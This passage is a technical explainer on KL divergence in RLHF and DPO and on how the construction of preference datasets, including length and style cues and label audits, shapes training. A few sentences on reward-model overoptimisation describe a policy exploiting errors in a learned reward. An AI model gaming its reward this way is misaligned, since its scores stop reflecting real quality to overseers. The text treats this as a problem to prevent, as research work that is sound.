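# KL divergence in preference optimisation and how the preference data affects it

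## Preference pairs, the reference model and KL divergence

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, and training makes responses like the better one more probable. Preference optimisation usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce given responses. Comparisons are useful at that point because they are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) mention in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

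This kind of training can also move a model far from its starting point, sometimes without improving its text. Practitioners therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and try to hold the new model near it. They usually measure the distance between the two with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. How much the divergence grows during training depends on a coefficient called β and, to a large degree, on the preference pairs.

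### Responses, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on training language models with human judgements, starts by treating a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y for prompt x. The reference model is written π_ref(y|x).

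The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities and is usually tiny, so people work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the token log-probabilities. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139.

A preference pair is a prompt x with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the standard recipe the SFT model writes both responses and a human annotator picks one. To learn anything from the pick, a training method needs some account of how picks come about, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x,y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another is

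p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference counts. Add the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, and every preference probability stays where it was. This looks like a technicality, but DPO depends on it.

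The model is more a convenient assumption than a finding about people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists two ways in which real preferences depart from it, neither of which a single reward scale can represent. Preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ from one another in ways that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal.

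### KL divergence and its two directions

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, where the average runs over responses from the policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. At a divergence of 1 nat, responses sampled from the policy are e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, averaged as a geometric mean.

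It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions changes the answer. Take a prompt with only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio, policy to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.693 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | +1.386 |

The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), weights the log-ratios by the policy's probabilities, which gives 0.3 × (−0.693) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.347 nats. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), flips the signs of the log-ratios and weights them by the reference model's probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1.386) = 0.277 nats. In texts on preference training, "the KL" without a qualifier nearly always means the reverse KL.

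*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that reverse KL is high when the policy favours responses that the reference model would hardly ever produce, whereas forward KL is high when the policy gives very little probability to responses that the reference model produces often. In the example, the reverse KL would be infinite if the reference model had given response C a probability of zero, and the forward KL would be infinite if the policy had given A a probability of zero.

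Forward and reverse KL also need different samples, which matters more in practice. Forward KL is an average over the reference model's responses. That model never changes, so one batch of samples can be used throughout training. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's responses, and the policy changes at every step, so computing or controlling reverse KL requires repeatedly drawing new responses from it. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) base much of their argument in *The Importance of Online Data* on this difference.

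### The penalty in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way of using preference pairs, and it has two stages. A reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a single number as its output, first fits the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs: training adjusts it to make log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) as large as possible on average. The policy then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), shifts the policy so as to maximise

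E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

with the expectation over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy. The coefficient β is a price. At β = 0.1, one more nat of divergence is worth paying for if it brings more than 0.1 of reward.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. The reward model is only a rough measure of quality, fitted to a finite set of responses, most of them of the kind that the SFT model writes. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike the responses the reward model was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) describes how the reward model may then give high scores to poor responses, which further training reinforces. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also justifies the penalty on the grounds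 that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may end up exploiting its errors.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes the KL penalty as also rewarding variety. Without any penalty, the best policy in theory gives all its probability to the one highest-scoring response. In that paper's experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task itself, since the annotators judged style and the experimenters relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Rafailov, Chittepu and their co-authors, citing earlier experiments on reward models, say that the penalty alone has proved inadequate to prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model.

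In practice, the training code applies the penalty token by token. For each token the policy generates, it subtracts β times the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities, and it adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. The penalty therefore applies to text from the current policy.

### The policy that maximises the objective

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and DPO comes from it. Fix one prompt. KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit under one expectation:

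E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Now write r as β log exp(r/β) and move it inside the logarithm. What remains is −β times the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to 1. Call their sum Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and divide by it:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

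The objective then takes a form that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) sets down in one line:

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π_r).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The other term is a penalty that is zero when π equals π_r and positive otherwise, so π_r is the unique optimal policy. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

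In the three-response example, let β = 1 and let A, B and C have rewards 0, 0.693 and 2.079, so that the multipliers are 1, 2 and 8. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2, gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which is the policy in the table. Its objective value is log 2 = 0.693, compared with 0.416 for the reference model. Halving β squares the multipliers, to 1, 4 and 64. The optimal policy then gives C a probability of 0.78, and the divergence from the reference rises from 0.35 to 1.34 nats.

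A response with probability zero under the reference model also has probability zero under π_r, however high its finite reward, because multiplying zero by a finite number gives zero.

### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

Using the formula for π_r directly on a language model is infeasible because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. RLHF avoids computing this sum by using reinforcement learning, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and their colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids it by using algebra.

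Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term, β log Z(x), is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so when the two rewards go into it the term cancels. What is left is a preference probability in terms of two policies, with no reward model in it:

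p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( β log[π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The last step is to put the trainable model π in the place of the unknown π_r and to choose its parameters so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. Call β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] the implicit reward of a response, and the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one the margin. Then the loss is

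L_DPO = −E[log σ(margin)],

averaged over the pairs in the dataset. In the running example, still at β = 1, the implicit rewards of C and A are 1.386 and −0.693. The margin of 2.079 equals the true difference in reward, as it should once log Z has dropped out.

Computing the loss for each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert writes the calculation in four lines of code. At the first step the policy is normally identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the loss starts at a different value, the training run probably has a mistake.

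The derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response independently of the others, which no neural network of realistic size can do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that, without this freedom, DPO arrives at the nearest reward function the network can express, where "nearest" weights each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. In the paper's worked example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter, which can raise the probability of the response worth 2 only by lowering that of the response worth 3. If most pairs compare the responses worth 2 and 1, DPO raises the probability of the response worth 2, so the best response becomes less likely and the average reward falls below its starting value. This happens even though the preferences follow the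 true rewards and the data is unlimited.

This constructed example shows that the mix of comparisons in a dataset can change the outcome even when the labels are correct. It has only one parameter and a large β, so we can't infer from it how often the same problem would occur in a model with billions of parameters.

### The gradient, factor by factor

The gradient of the loss shows what one training step does with one pair:

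∇L_DPO = −β · E[ σ(−margin) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ) ].

(The appendix of the 2023 paper prints the sigmoid's argument with the opposite sign. The version in its main text, which Lambert also derives, is the correct one.)

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign in front. Each step therefore moves along ∇log π(y_w|x), the direction that makes the chosen response more probable, and against ∇log π(y_l|x), the direction that makes the rejected response more probable. Both terms have the same coefficient, but they act on shared parameters, so the chosen response can lose probability too, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

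The factor σ(−margin) is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the policy already orders the pair. At a margin of zero, the weight is one half. When the policy has the order wrong, with a margin of −2 for instance, the weight is 0.88 and the pair strongly affects the update. At the example's margin of 2.079, the weight is one ninth. Rafailov and colleagues found the weight important in their experiments, because a naive version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate. The weight never reaches zero, so a pair that always carries the same label keeps pushing its two responses apart, more and more weakly, for as long as training continues.

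β appears twice, once in front of the expression and once inside the margin, and the second place has the larger consequence. At β = 1 a margin of 2.079 requires the odds of chosen against rejected to rise to 8 times their value under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper, the same margin requires a factor of 8 to the tenth power, about a billion. That sounds alarming and is less so over a long text, since a billionfold change comes to about 0.1 nats per token on a response of 200 tokens. Still, with a small β the weight on a pair stays high until the probabilities have moved a long way.

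### Where the loss constrains the policy

The RLHF objective contains KL(π‖π_ref), an average over responses from the policy. The DPO loss is derived from this KL-penalised objective but has no KL term itself. It uses the reference model only in the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset, and training on it draws no samples from the policy. At the exact optimum, with unlimited data covering every response, DPO gives the same policy as the KL-penalised objective. Otherwise, the loss constrains only the differences between log-ratios for responses in the dataset and does not determine the rest of the distribution.

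Suppose that there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and that the dataset compares only A and C, with C preferred. The policy in the table gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and its loss is 0.118 at β = 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.003, 0.993 and 0.004 has the same loss, because the ratio of C's probability to A's is the same. But its divergence from the reference model is 1.16 nats instead of 0.35, and it almost always writes B, which nobody has judged.

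Rafailov and colleagues (2024) experimented with a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step, as a language model chooses among tokens. The dataset held one preference between two sequences. After supervised training on the preferred sequence, the researchers applied DPO and two related losses. Both sequences became less likely, and a substantial part of the probability they lost went to sequences outside the data.

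In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that seems to contradict this: a gradient descent step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a good response that is outside the data. The theorem describes a model in which each response has, in effect, its own parameters. In a network, all responses share parameters, so the probabilities of responses outside the data do change, but no term in the loss controls how. They may still change in the right direction. Song and colleagues construct a case in which DPO raises the probability of the best response, even though it does not appear in any pair, because its features resemble those of the responses in the pairs.

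The same paper shows that the divergence is bounded for RLHF's optimal policy but has no bound in DPO. If a reward model's scores lie between −R and R, a policy can gain at most 2R of reward by leaving the reference model, so the optimal policy's divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is 20 nats, which is loose. In the counterexample for DPO, the reference model gives one of three responses zero probability. A policy whose implicit rewards are nearly right on the other two can still give the third a little probability, which makes its reverse KL infinite. Real language models give every string some probability, so the equivalent problem in practice is a large divergence, not an infinite one.

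The researchers measured this divergence on a task of summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. After one pass through the preference data, DPO had moved the smaller model 44.9 nats from its reference and the larger one 69.0. When they trained the same models with the DPO loss plus a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy, the divergence fell to 27.1 and 49.0 nats. Quality also rose. Averaged over three runs, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred went from 42.2% to 46.4% for the smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the larger. On this task, then, some of plain DPO's movement away from the reference model was of no use. The loss would not have revealed this, because two policies with equal losses can lie at very different distances from the reference model. Measuring the distance requires drawing responses from the policy and comparing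 their probabilities under both models.

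## Building a dataset of preference pairs

DPO learns to tell good responses from bad ones only from the preference pairs. To build the pairs, people collect prompts, obtain candidate responses, score or label them, select two for each prompt and filter the result. These choices determine which responses training makes more likely and which it makes less likely, and how the two groups differ in ways other than quality.

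Much of the trouble with preference pairs comes from differences between the chosen and rejected responses that are unrelated to quality. If the chosen responses are usually longer, training can lower the loss by making the model write longer responses, and the loss has no term that distinguishes this from writing better ones. Pan and colleagues treat the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt as independent draws from two distributions, and prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss depends on the ratio between those distributions, whether quality or style produced it.

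### Prompts

Most prompts come from logs of real conversations or from existing instruction datasets, some of which a language model wrote. Logs reflect what users ask for, including many vague requests. Instruction datasets are tidier and let the builder control the mix of tasks. Maths and programming problems are also useful because a program can often check the answers and so supply the labels.

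Vague prompts make preference labels less reliable. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate the prompts in five open preference datasets. The model rated 35% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 as average or worse, compared with less than a quarter in each of the other four. The researchers argue that an underspecified prompt gives an annotator little reason to prefer either response, so the label is nearly random.

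Some preference datasets also include prompts from benchmarks. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, includes questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model trained on UltraFeedback may score well on TruthfulQA partly because it has seen the questions.

### Candidate responses

The most convenient source of responses is the model that is about to go through preference training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the model generates several responses to each prompt, often five, and a reward model scores them. Because the chosen and rejected responses come from the same model, they share its vocabulary and formatting habits. However, no chosen response can be better than the model's best attempt. The sampling temperature also matters, because a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens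 more random. At a very low temperature the responses are nearly identical, which can make training harder. Xiao, Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 in their own experiments.

Responses can instead come from a pool of other models. UltraFeedback used 17, including GPT-4. These responses span a wider range of quality, and the chosen ones include some that the model being trained could not have written. For the same reason, that model may give them very low probability. The responses also differ in style depending on which model wrote them.

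Two papers that both mention training on UltraFeedback may have used quite different pairs, because the responses don't always come from the dataset. Xiao and colleagues took only its prompts and generated new responses with the models they were training.

### Scores and labels

Human annotators can pick the better of two responses, rank several or rate each one separately. Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, published in 2022, holds roughly 170,000 comparisons from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and chose between two replies. For the harmlessness part, the crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies. Such choices record which reply was better, but not by how much.

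A ranking has the same limitation but yields more pairs. Ranking five responses gives ten pairs. The best response is chosen in four of them, the worst is rejected in four, and the middle one is chosen twice and rejected twice. The chosen and rejected distributions therefore overlap heavily. Ranking itself adds no stylistic difference between chosen and rejected responses, but if annotators like long answers, the chosen responses will tend to be long.

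A language model can judge responses much more cheaply than people can. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o scored those for Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that length, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own text can sway such judges. A reward model has similar weaknesses, but it gives every response a numerical score, so the builder can control the quality gap within each pair.

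When a problem has a known answer, correctness can determine which response is preferred. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) uses a dataset that pairs correct solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with incorrect ones. Both sides come from the same model, but the incorrect solutions may still be systematically longer or shorter.

### Selecting two of five samples

For example, a model might write five answers to the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?", and a reward model then scores each one from 0 to 10.

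| Response | Content | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explains that starch recrystallises faster in the cold | 9 | 180 |
| B | Gives the same reason with little detail | 7 | 90 |
| C | Gives the same reason amid general advice on storage | 6 | 210 |
| D | Blames the dry air in the fridge | 5 | 120 |
| E | Claims that the fridge keeps bread fresh | 3 | 60 |

The same five answers give different pairs under different selection rules. For the last rule in the next table, suppose the model writes fifteen more answers, and the best of them, F, scores 10 and has 190 tokens.

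| Selection rule | Chosen and rejected | Quality gap | Extra tokens in the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A, E | 6 | 120 |
| Best against second best | A, B | 2 | 90 |
| Best against a random other | A with B, C, D or E | 2, 3, 4 or 6 (mean 3.75) | 60 on average |
| All pairs from a full ranking | Ten pairs | 1 to 6 (mean 2.8) | 42 on average |
| Best of 20 against worst of the first five | F, E | 7 | 130 |

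If these scores were Bradley-Terry rewards, an annotator would prefer the lower-scored response in 27% of cases for a pair with a gap of 1, and about once in 400 for the pair of A and E. The best-against-worst rule therefore gives reliable labels as well as a large gap. But because it takes chosen responses from the top of the reward model's scale and rejected ones from the bottom, it also amplifies any bias in the reward model. If the model gave longer responses higher scores, for example, the rule would also widen the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses.

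Pairing the best response with a random other one, instead of the worst, changes only the rejected responses, which then resemble the model's ordinary output. The gap between chosen and rejected responses is smaller and varies more. For some prompts, both answers will be right and the label will mostly reflect differences in detail.

Drawing more samples per prompt widens the expected gap between the best and worst scores. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, this gap is 2.3 standard deviations with five samples and 5.5 with 200. Pairing the best of five samples with a random one of the other four gives an expected gap of about 1.5 standard deviations.

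Xiao and colleagues wanted finer control over the gap. They drew 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the best, the worst, and the ones closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They then built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings, using the same prompts. Based on the training results, they preferred to use a response about two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one, rather than the worst. When drawing 200 samples is impractical, they propose the rule in the last row of the table, which pairs the best of all n samples with the worst of only five.

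The paper calls the worst of five responses a good proxy for the position two standard deviations below the mean. The proxy is loose, because the worst of five normal draws is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The rejected responses it produces are therefore less bad than those that worked best in the search. The normal distribution is also an approximation, which the paper illustrates with only two prompts.

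### Pairs whose origin supplies the label

A builder can skip scoring altogether by obtaining the two responses in different ways, one of which should give better text.

The simplest method pairs a strong model with a weak one and always labels the strong model's response as chosen. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) applied this rule to the prompts of the Tülu 3 preference data, in place of the GPT-4o annotations. It generated every chosen response with a single small model, such as Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, and the rejected responses with a weaker one. The chosen responses were no better than what the 8-billion-parameter model being trained could write itself, so the useful signal had to come from the difference within each pair. Some labels will be wrong, because the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer. Any consistent difference between the two models' responses will also be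 a consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses.

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), a small model writes the chosen responses with a decoding method that favours tokens whose probability rose during that model's preference training. The larger model goes through SFT on these responses and then writes the rejected ones. SFT brings the distribution of rejected responses closer to that of the chosen ones, so less of the difference between them comes from style.

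Minimal revision holds style constant more directly. In CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), a stronger model makes small improvements to a response from the model in training. The original becomes the rejected response and the revision becomes the chosen one. The rejected response is therefore typical of the model, and the chosen one stays close to it, differing only where the reviser made changes. This similarity can be a problem, because training on nearly identical responses can lower the probability of both.

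Revision can also turn a good response into a rejected one. Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of more than 55,000 pairs, uses working programs as the chosen responses and copies with inserted bugs as the rejected ones. But Djuhera and colleagues found many pairs in which the code was functionally the same and only the chosen version had explanatory comments. A model can learn from such pairs to write comments without learning anything about bugs.

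In RLCD, one model answers the same prompt twice, once with an instruction to show the desired quality, such as harmlessness, and once with an instruction to show its opposite. The instructions move the two response distributions away from the model's ordinary output in opposite directions, which gives a strong contrast in that quality. The stored pair contains the original prompt without either instruction. The instructions may also change tone and length, and when the model ignores one of them, the preference label is unreliable.

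A fourth method uses a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) used it to help a model recall facts from documents it had already trained on. The chosen responses were built from the source text using a single template, and the rejected ones were sampled from the model. The method assumes that the model's attempts are wrong, but a judge model rated about two thirds of them as agreeing with the reference answer on the facts and differing only in format, length or wording. DPO on these pairs would mostly have taught a writing style while making correct answers less likely.

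### Style and length as predictors of the label

Curci and colleagues offer a simple measure of how well a superficial feature predicts the label. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Guess that the response with the list is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both have a list or neither does. Suppose that the model behind the chosen responses writes a list with probability p_c, that the model behind the rejected ones does so with probability p_r, and that they write independently. The guess is then right with probability

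p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r).

With p_c = 0.9 and p_r = 0.3, the guess is right 80% of the time. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't reduce this figure, because the difference comes from the two models. An average over the whole dataset can also hide this difference. If the first model uses more lists in maths and the second uses more in programming, the overall figure may be 50% even though lists predict the label well within each subject.

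The researchers measured response length in pairs from several combinations of a larger and a smaller model. With Qwen3 4B against Qwen3 0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, and the median difference was 510 characters. For Gemma 2 27B against 9B, the figures were 87% and 723 characters. Lengths barely differed for OLMo 2 7B against 1B, where the chosen response was longer in 48% of pairs and the median difference was zero. In a comparison dataset of responses from many models, labelled by a judge, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs, by a median of 64 characters.

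Responses of equal length can still differ in style. For two pairs of models, one of them an OLMo 2 pair, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to school maths problems, using formatting features such as bold type and hash marks but not length. Its AUROC was 83% for one pair and 100% for the other. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so 50% is chance.) The researchers selected one of the pairs to show how extreme the problem can get, and both tests covered only maths. DPO on pairs from just two models gave worse results than DPO on the comparison dataset, but the researchers did not manipulate the formatting in that experiment, so it doesn't prove that formatting was the cause.

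Using more generators should weaken such cues. The researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, they drew two tiers, then one model from each, and labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen. This helped three of the four models they trained. The method cannot remove the cues completely, because only middle-tier models produce both chosen and rejected responses. A larger pool also doesn't help with habits that strong models share, such as writing longer answers.

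### Filters

Some filters are routine. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that had reached the token limit, because a model can easily learn to use an unfinished answer as a cue. People who merge several datasets also remove duplicate prompts, which would otherwise count twice.

A limit on the difference in length is more of a trade-off. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes a limit of 100 tokens. In the bread example, this would exclude the pair of A and E. The largest remaining score gap would be 4, from either A and D or B and E, so the builder would give up a third of the gap to keep length from predicting the label.

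Yamamoto and Kawahara's chosen and rejected responses differed in style in every pair, so deleting the pairs with a factually correct rejected response would have left the same difference in style in the rest. Instead, they kept those pairs and reversed the labels. If p is the share of pairs in which the rejected response is wrong, these pairs keep a weight of 1 and the reversed pairs get a weight of p/(1 − p), which makes the two effects on style cancel. With p = 1/3, the reversed pairs get a weight of 1/2, and 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0. The cancellation is exact only at the first step of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

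A builder can also score finished pairs with another reward model and remove those in which the rejected response scores higher. Djuhera and colleagues did this on a large scale.

### What the open datasets contain

Most companies do not publish their preference data, so comparisons have to rely on open datasets. The audit covered five of these and used Llama 3.3 70B to classify their prompts. The last column gives the resulting shares of information-seeking, maths and coding tasks.

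| Dataset | Size | Responses | Basis of the labels | Information, maths, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mixture (TuluDPO) | 272,898 pairs | Many open and proprietary models | Largely GPT-4o annotation | 38%, 17%, 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | 17 models | GPT-4 scores | 49%, 4%, 13% |
| ORPO mixture | 44,218 pairs | Existing open datasets | Labels of those datasets, with minimum scores for chosen responses | 38%, 29%, 9% |
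| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Model responses, mostly to prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations | Human ratings | 51%, 3%, 5% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Programs, with and without inserted bugs | Method of construction | 0%, 0%, 100% |

The shares are approximate. Another table in the same paper lists maths as 5% of the Tülu 3 mixture instead of 17%. The mixture draws on more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback, so training on both datasets would repeat many prompts.

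*Olmo 3* describes a more recent mixture that combines pairs of responses from a larger and a smaller model, pairs judged by a GPT model, and multi-turn conversations. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo developers found that judged pairs and strong-against-weak pairs complement each other and that neither kind is strictly better. The Olmo 3 recipe applies DPO after SFT and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

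### The audit of the labels

Djuhera and colleagues also scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In four of the five datasets, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful answer. The score differences in HelpSteer2 clustered around zero, which suggests that the two responses in many of its pairs are about equally good.

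Disagreement with a reward model does not prove that a label is wrong. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time, the reward model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will then agree on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of pairs, which is within the range the audit found, although only 10% of the labels are wrong. The researchers rescored two datasets with a second reward model and obtained similar distributions of score differences. This provides limited support, because two reward models can produce similar distributions while disagreeing about which pairs are faulty.

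Some of the incoherence has known causes. GPT-4 sometimes gave both UltraFeedback responses in a pair the same score, which makes their order arbitrary. For HelpSteer2, the audit's own method may have caused some of the incoherence. Annotators had rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the researchers made pairs by comparing mean scores. If the mean covers all five ratings, a response scores higher for being more verbose.

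The researchers then built their own mixture, UltraMix. They kept pairs whose prompt was good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and whose chosen response scored above the rejected one. From these they removed the quarter of each dataset with the lowest-scoring chosen responses, but for the code dataset they kept only the top fifth. After deduplication, 170,000 pairs remained. Models trained on this version were worse at following instructions and coding than those trained on the Tülu 3 mixture, so the researchers added 17,000 maths and coding pairs. They then added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality. Most of the final 190,000 pairs come from the Tülu 3 mixture, and UltraMix keeps a little over half of that mixture.

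Using one score threshold for all prompts has a theoretical weakness. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so the reward model's training does not make a score of 3 on one prompt comparable with a score of 3 on another. The threshold may therefore remove whole types of task along with poor responses. This could explain why the first version was short of information-seeking and reasoning prompts, though the filter on prompt quality could also be the cause.

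UltraMix nevertheless outperformed the Tülu 3 mixture while using 30% fewer pairs. The average score over 14 benchmarks rose from 54.0 to 56.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 59.6 to 62.1 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Llama model gained 6.5 points on TruthfulQA, which supplied some of UltraFeedback's prompts, but this accounts for only about half a point of its 2-point average gain.

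UltraMix changes the prompts, the mix of tasks and the labels together, so its results don't isolate the effect of the incoherent labels. The researchers ran a narrower test on HelpSteer3, a newer human-annotated dataset. Removing only the pairs in which the rejected response scored higher raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with large score gaps lowered the average for both models.

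## How far a dataset asks the model to move

For an idealised dataset, a formula gives the policy with the lowest DPO loss, so we can calculate that policy's KL divergence from the reference model before training. The formula depends only on β, the reference model's probabilities and the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Real datasets often imply a much larger divergence than the formula predicts because of how their labels are produced.

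### The policy with the lowest loss

Fix a prompt. Suppose that every chosen response is a draw from a distribution π_w and every rejected response is an independent draw from another distribution π_l. The theorem of Pan and colleagues then gives the optimal policy as

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to sum to 1.

Their proof differentiates the loss with respect to the policy, but counting labels leads to the same place. Take any two responses, a and b. Pairs with a chosen and b rejected occur in proportion to π_w(a)π_l(b), and pairs the other way round in proportion to π_w(b)π_l(a). Among all pairs of these two responses, the share in which a is the chosen one is

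π_w(a)π_l(b) / [π_w(a)π_l(b) + π_w(b)π_l(a)] = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s(y) = log[π_w(y)/π_l(y)].

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with s as the reward, and it follows from independence alone, whatever the annotators intended. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the policy's prediction, σ(margin), equals that share. The margin must therefore be s(a) − s(b) for every two responses, so the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) must equal s plus a constant. Solving for π gives the theorem. Only one policy satisfies these conditions, because the ratios between a policy's probabilities identify it completely. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) builds a family of losses on this fact.

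Pan and colleagues also show that the same policy minimises KL(π‖π_w) − KL(π‖π_l) + β · KL(π‖π_ref). This objective falls as the policy moves towards the chosen responses and away from the rejected ones, and its last term adds a penalty of β for each nat of divergence from the reference model.

Here is an example with three possible responses:

| Response | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
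|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.672 | 0.990 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.060 | 0.0000001 |

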